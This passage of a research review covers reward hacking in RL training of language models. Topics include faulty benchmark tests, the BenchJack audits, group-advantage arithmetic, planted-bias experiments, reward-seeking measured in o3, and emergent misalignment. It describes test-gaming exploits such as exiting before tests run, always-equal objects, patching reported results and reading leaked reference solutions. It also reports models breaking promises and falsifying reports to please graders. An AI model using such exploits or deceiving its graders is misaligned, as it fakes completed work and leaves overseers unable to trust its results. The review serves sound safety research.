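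The gate catches only one of the two errors. It shows that a test accepts the reference solution, but the model judge still decides whether the test would reject the wrong repair, so the 9 repaired tasks depend partly on the judge being right. Running each test on the wrong repair as well would show whether the test rejects it. A test could still give the correct result in both runs and reject some other correct solution, as the pylint test does with any repair that uses a different function name.

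### Checks that reject correct work

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove such tests. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, partly because many false fails remained. At least six engineers had reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent of these tasks. In 35.5 percent the tests required particular implementation details, like the function name in pylint, and in 18.8 percent they checked behaviour that the instruction never mentioned. One task, from the mathematics library SymPy, described a single bug but had tests for three.

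Other writers often misquote this result. Wang and colleagues cite it as showing that incorrect solutions could pass more than half of a sample of tasks, but the faults OpenAI described mainly cause correct solutions to fail. The result also doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 had trouble with, and unfair tests can cause such trouble. The 59.4 percent amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16 percent of the benchmark's 500. Nobody re-examined the 362 tasks outside the sample, which may include more faulty ones.

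OpenAI's other reason was that models had seen the answers in training. Each model it tested, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the bug report for some tasks. This makes false fails worse than a loss of points, because when a test rejects honest work, the remaining passes come largely from models that already know the answer or guess it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the instruction did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that parameter from a later version of Django.

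OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, then withdrew that recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Human-supervised agents counted 200 broken tasks, and teams of five engineers counted 249. A minority of the faults were tests with too little coverage, which can pass wrong solutions. The agents identified this as the main fault in 4.1 percent of all tasks, and the engineers did so in 9.4 percent. Both figures are well below Rajan's 28.5 percent, but the benchmarks and methods differ. OpenAI's reviewers judged tests that an automatic filter had already flagged, whereas Rajan had a model try to beat every test in the sample.

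Frontier models reached 80.3 percent on SWE-bench Pro, more than the share of tasks that OpenAI considers sound. The copied repairs that Jain found on the same benchmark probably explain part of the excess, though a model can also pass some broken tasks by guessing an unstated requirement correctly.

### High scores without solving a task

An attacker who can influence the check itself can defeat it even when the tests are strong. Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to audit a benchmark in three stages. The agent first maps where the scoring program handles anything a tested model could have changed. It then searches for the eight classes of flaw, and finally writes an exploit and runs it. The exploit must go through the benchmark's official procedure and use only information and actions available to a tested model.

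BenchJack audited ten benchmarks covering programming, web browsing, desktop and command-line tasks. It found 219 flaws and produced a working exploit for every benchmark. On nine of the ten, the exploits earned nearly perfect scores without solving any tasks. On four benchmarks whose basic design was sound, repeated rounds of attack and repair reduced the share of hackable tasks from nearly all to under 10 percent.

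These scores are a worst case. BenchJack's agent reads the benchmark's code before it designs an exploit, while a model doing an ordinary task usually can't see how the check works. The audit shows how much reward is available without doing the work, but not how often a model would find an exploit. Training makes finding one more likely, since it gives a model thousands of attempts and rewards any that happen to succeed.

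### The leaks in Xiaomi's environments

Xiaomi released some of its training environments, giving outsiders a rare look at what a large developer uses. In the LessWrong post *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, CMLKevin and Sun (2026) wrote that two thirds of these environments leaked information through their Git logs, the recorded history of the code. They give no count or method for this figure, but they link to an analysis of reward hacking in MiMo by the testing company Vals AI, so it is probably second-hand.

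*Avalon-M1* (2026) gives first-hand support for the leak, though not for its extent. It describes training on several open collections of environments and reports that Xiaomi's coding environment had reference solutions on a separate branch of the project history, where the model could read them. It also reports comparable faults elsewhere: SWE-Gym exposed the original fix through its project history, SWE-rebench V2 included the names of hidden tests in its feedback to the model, and some R2E-Gym tasks had no instruction.

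Xiaomi's account is hard to reconcile with this. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, the company removed all history after each task's starting point, cleared leftover files and blocked access to outside networks. It then had an agent search for remaining exploits. The agent found many that the company had not seen in training, and Xiaomi repaired the environments and repeated the search until the agent found no more exploits in any of them. The released environments may differ from the ones that went through this process, or the agent may have missed the branch. If the agent missed it, a failed search is weak evidence that no exploits exist, even after many rounds.

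### What benchmark audits reveal about private environments

Most developers do not release their training environments, so outsiders have to reason from benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified still contained dozens of unfair tests after three experts reviewed every task, and few buyers paying $200 to $2,000 per task can afford that much review. However, developers can keep correcting their environments while using them. The *Avalon-M1* team audited its environments before training and then read the model's attempts throughout the run, merging 305 fixes across 114 collections of environment code. Some of those fixes dealt with broken tasks rather than false passes, so the count can't be used to calculate a false-pass rate, but it does show that the audit before training missed many problems.

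Private environments are also likely to have different flaws from benchmarks. A newly invented task on a synthetic website has no published repair to copy and no answer for the model to have memorised. But audits of tests written by human programmers give little evidence of how often a model makes the same mistake in both a reference solution and its check. The closest measurements are Rajan's R2E-Gym sample and GPT-5.4's review of EvoEnv. Both samples are small, and the second again used a model as the judge.

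None of these audits measures *f* for a model in training. A developer could estimate it by randomly sampling the attempts that passed and using human reviewers or a more reliable check to determine which ones completed the task. The developer would have to repeat the estimate during training, because a model that discovers an exploit early can later use it in most of its attempts.

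## Why training finds exploits and makes them common

A check's false pass rate can rise during training even if nobody changes the check, because the model changes. The argument for expecting this has four steps:

1. The check accepts some attempts that did not do the task.
2. The model acts partly by chance, so it occasionally makes such an attempt.
3. The update makes whatever earned a high reward more likely.
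4. The model therefore makes such attempts more often, which gives the update more of them to reinforce.

Auditors have found false passes in most of the collections they examined. Whether training finds an exploit and makes it common depends on how rare the exploit is and on the rewards of the other attempts in its group.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the general observation that a measure goes wrong once someone optimises it. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who described a case in monetary policy in 1975. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that almost any proxy is hackable. Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the owner values each clean room equally.

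If the robot is rewarded only for cleaning the attic, it earns more by cleaning the attic than by cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, but the owner would prefer the bedroom and kitchen clean. If it is rewarded for the attic and the bedroom, this conflict disappears among robots that clean the same rooms every day, even though the reward still ignores the kitchen. The conflict returns if robots can act at random. A robot that always cleans the kitchen but randomly skips the attic one day in ten earns less than a robot that cleans only the attic, yet it cleans nearly twice as many rooms.

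The theorem does not measure how much the owner loses in such a conflict. Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative, and they leave open the question of when it is safe to optimise a hackable proxy a little. Nearly every set of tests is hackable under it, so the label doesn't distinguish tests that would ruin a training run from tests that would do no harm. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a narrower definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, in which a proxy that correlates with the true reward is hackable only if the policy that maximises the proxy does worse on the true reward than a reference policy. This definition still depends on the policy that maximises the proxy, which training may never reach.

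### One exploit in a group of eight

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task. One uses an exploit and passes, and the other seven try honestly and fail. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the exploit has an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.33 = +2.65 and each failure has an advantage of −0.38. Of the eight attempts, the update makes only the exploit more likely.

Now suppose four of the seven honest attempts pass. The exploit's advantage falls to +0.77, and each of the four honest solutions receives the same advantage.

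| Honest attempts that pass | Advantage of the exploit | Advantage of each failure | Exploit's share of the positive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 7 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 100% |
| 1 of 7 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 50% |
| 4 of 7 | +0.77 | −1.29 | 20% |
| 7 of 7 | 0 | none fail | none |

The exploit earns a reward of 1, the same as an honest solution. Honest passes protect the model from learning the exploit only by contributing most of the update.

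Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, compare group comparison to natural selection, in which kinds of answer that earn more than the average spread and the others decline. They worked out what happens when a check makes random errors. The average advantage of a correct answer over a wrong one is then

*J* / σ, where *J* = true pass rate − false pass rate

and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as *J* is positive, wrong answers become rarer and the errors only slow learning down. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty checks, gives the reason: random false passes raise the average reward of all wrong answers equally, and subtracting the group's mean removes that increase. Rad and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on Python problems with artificial errors. Its accuracy rose when *J* was above zero and fell when *J*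 was below.

The argument still holds when a check accepts correct work more often than wrong work, as any usable check does. The formula gives every wrong answer the same chance of passing, but an exploit passes nearly every time. The update also can't choose correct answers directly, because it can only make the model take one approach more often than another. On a task that honest work solves 5 percent of the time, the honest approach passes 5 percent of the time and a reliable exploit passes every time, however low the check's average error rate is.

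*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of checking error on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The models started at about 20 percent correct and reached about 90 percent with a perfect check. Moderate random errors slowed this progress but didn't change the final accuracy much. When the check accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy rose and then stalled below its usual level. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to nearly zero.

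Rewarding a word also changed the rest of the answer. Models rewarded for "Certainly" opened with it and then mostly worked the sum correctly, while models rewarded for "python" wrote out a program and made up its output. Egashira and colleagues therefore measured whether answers with a given phrase tended to be better or worse than average before training rewarded the phrase. Rewarding a common phrase caused collapse if it had gone with wrong answers, but only a stall if it had gone with right ones.

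How common an exploit is at the start also matters. In the idealised model of Rad and colleagues, when several kinds of correct answer always pass, the one that was most common at the start eventually crowds out the rest, because training samples and reinforces it more often. An exploit that always passes should compete in the same way. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports an experiment in which exploits initially outnumbered correct programs. The faulty tests accepted 69.5 percent of the model's programs at the start, but only 30.5 percent were correct. After 20 rounds of group comparison, the tests accepted 99.4 percent, but only 2.2 percent were correct. Exploits displaced correct programs in all five repeats.

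### Rare exploits

If a model uses an exploit in 0.1 percent of its attempts, it has a 63 percent chance of using it at least once in 1,000 attempts and is almost certain to use it at least once in 10,000.

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) measured how fast rare behaviour spreads once it earns reward. In each training run of 100 rounds, a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned reward for using a particular word that the prompt did not mention. Each run rewarded a different word.

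| Word | Stories containing it before training | Rounds until half contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 (47.7% at round 100) |

Prime Intellect concludes that rare exploits spread slowly but are still unsafe. But the lowest rates in the table are rough estimates. All six percentages are multiples of 1/640, which suggests that the researchers sampled 640 stories and that "Tuesday" appeared in one of them. The word's true rate could be several times higher or lower.

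These stories also had no other requirements to meet, so only the word earned reward. In the experiments by Egashira and colleagues, correct sums also earned reward, and rare phrases that appeared with wrong answers became even rarer and did not affect training. An exploit that the model never produces can't spread, because the update can only raise the probability of behavior that occurred.

A single word is also much easier to produce by accident than most exploits in an office or coding environment. If an exploit takes five particular commands, and the model has a 10 percent chance of choosing each correct command, it will complete the exploit about once in 100,000 attempts. Models that understand what a test file does are much more likely to try the whole sequence, so the rate depends on the model as well as the environment.

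Once a rewarded word began to spread, it spread quickly. In a related experiment, the share of responses containing the word "silver" rose from almost zero to about half in roughly 20 rounds. The variation in reward within groups peaked when 34 to 58 percent of responses contained the word, which matches Bay and Yearick's result that the update is strongest when half of a group passes.

### Why difficulty matters

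The "silver" experiments used prompts with up to nine writing rules. In one, the model had to write about exercise in exactly five sentences, without commas, using the word "energy" at least twice. The reward combined a visible score for following the rules with a hidden bonus for "silver":

reward = (1 − *w*) × visible score + *w* × bonus

where *w* is the weight of the bonus. Prime Intellect kept the prompts and the bonus the same and changed how the visible score worked.

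| Visible score | How the model did on it | Rounds until half the responses contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Must satisfy every rule | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule counts | full marks from the start | 47 |
| Any one rule is enough | full marks from the start | 51 |
| Average over all rules | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

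The bonus took longest to spread where the model could steadily improve at the task itself, because of how responses are compared within a group. Suppose the bonus is worth 0.1, and one response in eight contains "silver" while all eight break the rules and score nothing for them. The response with "silver" gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it had earned a full point, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the bonus. The same happens if all eight get full marks for the rules.

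Now suppose four of the other responses follow the rules and earn 0.9, while the one with "silver" still breaks them. That response's advantage drops to −0.83, and the update makes the word less likely. In a task of medium difficulty, responses differ in quality, and those differences outweigh a small bonus. This effect slowed the spread of "silver" without stopping it.

The result for easy tasks probably does not carry over to an ordinary pass-or-fail check. "Silver" added reward on top of full marks, but a false pass gets only the same reward as an honest one. An exploit therefore gains nothing if the model always solves the task honestly, as in the last row of the group of eight, so only the hard tasks should be dangerous with these checks.

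*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) supports this with coding problems. Training on an easier set of problems slowed reward hacking and lowered its final rate. Extending these runs from 400 to 800 rounds made no significant difference, so the easier problems had not just delayed the hacking.

Difficulty also affects how often a model tries an exploit. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on the word game Wordle and two puzzles, each with deliberate flaws that a player could exploit. Most of the models used the flaws more often as the games became harder, with no further training. A hard task therefore makes exploits more frequent at the start of training and gives them a larger advantage when they pass the check. The worst case is an impossible task with a check that an exploit can pass, because only exploits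 can earn the reward, and automatic generation produces many impossible tasks.

Making a check stricter can help an exploit spread. When Prime Intellect added a rule that no word may contain the letter v, the bonus word "silver" spread more readily, even though it breaks the rule. This happened because so many ordinary words contain a v that the model could no longer raise its visible score much.

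Telling the models not to write about metals or metallic colours also backfired. With this instruction in the prompt, Llama 3.2 1B reached the take-off point for "silver" at round 41 instead of round 64, and a larger version with 3 billion parameters reached it at round 53 instead of round 66. Prime Intellect suggests that mentioning metals raises the likelihood of "silver" more than "do not" lowers it. This is plausible when the exploit is a word, but a prohibition on editing test files might work differently. Results were inconsistent when the prompt permitted the models to optimise for any scoring pattern. The smaller model took off at round 51 and the larger one did not take off within 100 rounds, so some of these differences may be chance.

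### Rule-learning puzzles

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied an exploit that nobody had planted. Its puzzles describe a set of trains and the cars they pull, and label each train eastbound or westbound. The task is to find a short logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it pulls a red car". The usual check applies the rule to the trains in the puzzle and passes it if every label is correct. A model can also pass by listing the answers: train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is westbound, and so on.

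To catch such lists, Helff and colleagues renamed every train and car but left the colours and other properties unchanged. The rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names doesn't. An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes the check with the original names and fails the one with the new names.

GPT-5 took shortcuts on 4 of 1,000 puzzles, and GPT-5 Nano, the smallest model in the family, took them on 368. GPT-5 Mini took shortcuts on 83 puzzles at its highest reasoning effort and on none at low effort. Nearly all the shortcuts were on the harder half of the puzzles. Models that Helff and colleagues believe were not trained with reinforcement learning against automatic checks, including GPT-4o and the Ministral models, took none.

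That comparison is weaker evidence about training than it looks, because OpenAI does not publish how it trains these models and Nano alone accounts for about three quarters of all the shortcuts. Among the open models, whose training is public, OLMo 3 32B had been through this kind of reinforcement learning and took no shortcuts, while its successor OLMo 3.1 had more of the same training and took 13.

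A direct experiment is more convincing. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on the puzzles for about 500 rounds. The first copy earned reward from the usual check, and the second from the check with new names. For the first copy, the scores from the two checks rose together until about round 250. Then the score from the usual check kept climbing while the other levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart, with a maximum reward of 10. For the second copy, the two scores stayed together throughout. The runs differed only in the check, so the faulty check caused the shortcuts. However, a single pair of runs can't show how reliably this happens or how the timing varies.

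Some of the tested models disguised their lists as rules, for example by writing that a train is eastbound if it has any one of several named cars. Helff and colleagues see this as a sign of pressure to conceal the exploit. But the usual check accepts both plain and disguised lists, so it doesn't reward concealment. The models may only have been following the format the task required.

### Overwhelming a model judge

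*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) reports an unplanned exploit that emerged during the training of an agent in a simulated smartphone with email, chat, calendar and other applications. The reward check compares every action that changes something on the phone with a reference solution. Details such as which email the agent answered must match exactly, and a language model judges whether free text, such as the content of a message, is equivalent to the reference.

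In search tasks, the agent only looks things up and then sends the user an answer. The check examines only that message, so whether the agent passes depends almost entirely on the judge. In one task, the agent had to find the contact who shared the most calendar events with the user. It learned to send a message that announced a result but gave a long tangle of nested "if" and "else" commands instead of a name, and the judge accepted it. The code in the agent's answers grew more complex during training.

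Froger and colleagues fixed the problem by having the judge also assess the style of each message, using the same criteria for every task. They saw no more reward hacking of this kind in later training runs. They don't report how common the exploit had become, so the case shows that an agent can find such a flaw without help, but it doesn't show how quickly.

They also compared the check's verdicts with human labels on 450 attempts by various models at the benchmark's tasks. The two agreed on 98 percent of the attempts, and 99 percent of those the check accepted were correct. But a model trained against the check can shift towards the kinds of answer that the judge gets wrong, and a sample like this may contain almost none of those.

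### Finding a bias and exploiting it

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell why a model finds one and not another. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHERRL, a system that adds one known bias to the reward at a time. A language model judge scores each response normally, and a second judge adds a bonus of 0.5 if the response has a chosen feature. The four features were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a specific format. Wang, Hao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on two sets of tasks, one for following instructions and one for medical questions.

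Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight settings. It never began in the other two (blessings in instruction following and the format in medical answers), perhaps because the model hardly ever produced those features on its own.

For each of the six, the researchers identified the round at which hacking began and compared it with an odds ratio from the first 60 rounds. The ratio is above 1 if the feature was more common in good responses than in poor ones.

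| Tasks | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Round at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Medical | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

In both sets of tasks, the model found a bias sooner when the rewarded feature tended to accompany good work. Training that rewards good responses also reinforces whatever comes with them, so the feature becomes more common before its own bonus has much effect. Egashira and colleagues found the same pattern with their phrases. However, each set of tasks has only three data points, and features also differ in how often the model produces them, which could explain part of the difference in timing.

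Biases also differed in how fast they spread after the model had found them. In five settings, the share of responses with the feature rose by at least 40 percent within 100 rounds. The format spread much more slowly. It was also hard to produce, as Qwen3-4B managed it in only 66 percent of trials when asked directly, compared with 95 to 100 percent for the other features. Changing the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0 made little difference to the format's spread, and its share took about 140 rounds to grow from 20 to 30 percent each time. A larger bonus did make hacking start earlier.

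The planted biases also hurt performance. On the medical benchmark, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training with the normal judge, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise.

### When exploits do not spread

Some attempts to produce reward hacking have failed. *Investigating reward hacking*, a report by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Some exploits were trivial, such as adding a particular comment to the code, and others were hard for the best open models of the time. Every problem description contained a hint from which a model could in principle work out the exploit.

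The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters and varied the number of turns, the mix of exploits and the training settings. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless prompted to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between scores on the exploitable check and a secure one grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Much of that gap came from genuine attempts with bugs that the weaker tests missed.

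A second experiment suggests that the models lacked the inclination to use exploits more than the ability to find them. EleutherAI fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When asked to find exploits, Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B both succeeded about 35 percent of the time. Without that request, GPT-OSS exploited the check in about 25 percent of cases, and Qwen in fewer than 5 percent. Training has little to reinforce when a model seldom tries an exploit, so the same environment can be safe for one model and not for another. The group's budget also limited the runs, and Prime Intellect's "Tuesday" shows that an exploit can spread slowly at first and then rapidly.

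*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) presents stronger counter-evidence from an experiment that Rajan had called the natural next step after auditing tests. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 short Python exercises. In five runs, the model earned reward for passing the original tests, about three per exercise. In five others, it had to pass about 105 newer, automatically generated tests. Zhang fixed the main hypotheses and methods in advance.

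The original tests rewarded many programs that the newer tests rejected. These programs made up 45.9 percent of passes on the 77 exercises that a check before training had marked as leaky, compared with 2.1 percent on the rest. Zhang examined all 2,821 of these apparent false passes and confirmed that the program was wrong in about 48 percent. In many of the others, the newer tests were at fault.

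But the share of false passes did not grow over 400 rounds, staying near the level it had reached in the first rounds. On exercises outside the training set, the models trained with the stricter tests scored only 0.2 points higher. Two other small models gave similar results, though the share stayed flat in one and fell slightly in the other. Zhang then trained both for 800 rounds and again found no growth, but for one of them the experiment could easily have missed a modest rise.

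In 12 to 14 percent of groups with at least one pass, every program that passed was wrong, so the update gave all the positive advantage to wrong programs. But these programs had little in common, so the update had no single trick to strengthen. In the largest cluster of confirmed errors, all 55 programs were different, and the untrained models had already been making the same mistakes.

The main difference in the experiments where exploits took over is probably that the same exploit worked on many tasks. A list of trains passes every puzzle, and "silver" fits into almost any response, but a program that happens to pass three weak tests doesn't help with the next exercise. Each time a reusable exploit succeeds, the model becomes more likely to use it on every other task. Automatic generation favours reusable exploits because so many of its tasks share one setup.

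## What models learn from being rewarded for exploits

Rewarding a reusable exploit may teach a model a narrow habit, such as ending the program before the tests run, or a more general strategy of working out what the check rewards and doing that. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, calls the general strategy *reward-seeking* and distinguishes it from reward hacking because many people confuse the two. Reward hacking is a kind of behaviour, while reward-seeking is a way of choosing behaviour by reasoning about what would earn high reward. Either can occur without the other, and Meinke gives an example of each combination.

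| | The model reasons about reward | The model does not reason about reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | It sees that it could hard-code the answers to the tests, concludes that this would earn more reward, and does it. | The boat in CoastRunners circles in its lagoon. The program steering it has no concept of a reward. |
| No reward hacking | It sees that it could hard-code the answers, expects a grader to catch this, and solves the task properly. | It solves the task as intended and never thinks about reward. |

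### Good behaviour for the wrong reason

Suppose the model makes a general repair in two attempts at the DeepChem task, once because the bug report asks for it and once because it expects a hidden test to catch a tailored fix. The two attempts may contain identical commands, in which case training reinforces both equally.

The reason starts to matter when the model expects a weak check or none. Meinke argues that competent reward-seekers behave well under oversight and badly as soon as they predict that graders are absent or easy to fool. Meinke's example is an incident in which models hacked into Hugging Face. Training had surely never rewarded breaking into that site, so Meinke concludes that the models were pursuing a high score rather than repeating a trick that had worked before. But a general habit of getting past obstacles could also explain the break-in, and one incident isn't enough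 to tell which explanation is right.

### Measuring reward-seeking

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to separate them by experiment in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The researchers, who include Meinke, work at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that changing its beliefs about what the grader rewards changes its behaviour. The grader can be the reward check in training, the scorer in a test, or a monitor that watches the deployed model.

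Models sometimes say in their written reasoning that they are trying to please the grader. One version of OpenAI's o3 was asked for a random odd number, noticed a stray block of data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers, and answered 4. But written reasoning doesn't reliably show when a model is doing this. On tests designed to provoke the behaviour, two versions of o3 acted to please graders in 39 to 42 percent of attempts but mentioned them in only 30 to 32 percent.

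Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work well either. The model may not believe the statement, or may recognise a test and do what it thinks the testers want to see. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs by further training on invented news articles, textbooks and research papers that treat a false claim as true. They made two copies of each model. The documents for one copy described a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, and users who prefer ordinary loops. The documents for the other copy reversed the preferences. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers calculated

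grader gap = share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − share of comprehensions when the grader prefers loops

If the copies write comprehensions 90 and 30 percent of the time, the gap is 60 points. A model that sides with users has a negative gap. If the documents only make comprehensions more likely in general, both percentages rise and the gap stays the same.

The researchers tested the measure on models whose inclinations they already knew. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes how they trained three copies of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B, one to flatter the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each copy sided with the authority it had learned to flatter. The grader gap was 33 points for the original GPT-OSS and 86 for a version that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had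 trained to reward-hack. The gap changed much less for a version of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 that had learned to hack less thoroughly.

#### The o3 training run

Højmark and colleagues then measured o3 at several stages of a reinforcement learning run that trained only for capability, with no safety training. The grader gap, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew during the run, though the strength of the trend varied by test. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap stayed small and changed little. So the later versions had not simply become better at absorbing documents or more obedient to authority in general.

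The effect was larger in a test of honesty, where the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it couldn't complete the task without it. The documents stated either that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
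|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke the promise about as often before seeing any documents as it did after seeing ones that described a grader that rewards finishing. So it was dishonest by default in this test, and became honest when the documents indicated that honesty would be rewarded. The result was similar in a test where the model was asked to falsify regulatory reports.

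This is strong evidence that the late version's behaviour depended on its beliefs about grading. It is weaker evidence about models in general, because all the stages come from one run and OpenAI gives its released models safety training that these versions never had. It also doesn't show that o3 wants reward for its own sake. One view in the discussion under the essay *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* is that o3 wants to "solve the task" in certain kinds of coding work and would not seize control of its own reward if it could. The grader gap can't settle this, since a model that values approval and one that uses it to get something else would both follow the grader.

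Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to be hard to train away. Developers usually correct a bad proxy by adding tasks on which following the proxy does not produce the intended behaviour, but a reward-seeker that correctly predicts the new grader does well on those tasks too. Punishing a particular misdeed may teach it only that graders punish that misdeed. High scores on tests of good behaviour are also less reassuring, because a reward-seeker tries to score well on them.

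#### A failed replication

Olmo 3, an open model, is well suited to a replication because its developer published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a project for an AI safety research course, applied the same method to Olmo 3 and did not find the effect.

The result counts against the idea that any reinforcement learning with automatic checks produces reward-seeking, and against Meinke's statement that models now become reward-seeking "pretty convergently". It casts less doubt on the finding about o3, because Olmo 3 is probably a much weaker model with much less of this training, and a model needs some understanding of graders before it can try to satisfy them. Olmo 3 took no shortcuts on the rule-learning puzzles of Helff and colleagues either, while its successor, which had more reinforcement learning, took a few.

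#### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait of the model more or less common. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

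If a developer splits a million training attempts evenly among ten environments, a trick that works in only one of them can be rewarded in at most 100,000 attempts. With a thousand environments, that falls to 1,000. A model that reasons about what the grader rewards can benefit in all million attempts in either case. In the toy model from an earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training is varied enough. The boundary is roughly a straight line on log-log axes, so each tenfold drop in the starting rate requires multiplying the variety by about the same factor.

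Doing the task carefully also works in every environment with sound checks. Variety alone should therefore favour general strategies over narrow tricks, without favouring honest work over reward-seeking or the reverse. False passes favour reward-seeking because they give extra reward only to a model that looks for them. Automatic generation increases the variety of environments and, if nobody catches the faulty checks, the number of false passes.

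### From exploits to wider misbehaviour

A model rewarded for exploits might learn to seek reward in general. It might also learn that it is the sort of system that breaks rules. When bad behaviour spreads from narrow training to unrelated situations, researchers call it *emergent misalignment*. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported an example in November 2025 in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*.

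The researchers started with a pretrained model and told it about several exploits, either through invented documents or hints in the prompt. They then trained it in coding environments that Anthropic used for its real models. One exploit ended the program with a success code before the tests could run. Another returned an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison in the tests came out true. A third added a file that changed the reported result to "passed".

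After the model learned to use the exploits, its behaviour worsened on all six of the researchers' tests of misconduct, none of which required cheating on code. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious people and tried to sabotage work. Its misconduct scores began to rise around when successful exploits passed 2 percent of attempts. The scores did not rise in a comparison run that used the same environments but discouraged the exploits, which suggests that the hacking caused the rise, not the coding practice.

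Safety training on ordinary chat conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved as an agent. Three measures helped: preventing the exploits, using more varied situations in safety training, and *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that exploits are acceptable. With inoculation prompting, the model still learned to hack, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared, so the reward alone did not determine what the model learned from the exploit.

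#### A partial reproduction on open models

Outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's model or environments, so a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) repeated the experiment with open ones. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom used two sizes each of Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS. They planted the same three exploits in an environment built from programming-contest problems and removed any problem that a strong model could solve in one try.

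In one version of the experiment, the prompt described the exploits and told the model not to use them. All four models learned to use them anyway under most settings. In the other version, the models trained on about 70,000 invented documents about the exploits and received no hints. Both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

Wider misbehaviour also appeared, but it varied across models and tests. The worst model trained on documents alone, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo, misbehaved in an average of 12.8 percent of cases across six tests. About five sixths of that average comes from one test, in which the model framed a colleague in 65 percent of cases. It scored 5.5 percent or less on each of the others. The increase is also uncertain, because a comparison model trained without working exploits became slightly more prone to misconduct too. The evidence is clearer for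 the larger Olmo, which averaged 5.7 and 6.3 percent in two runs, a significant increase over its comparison model.

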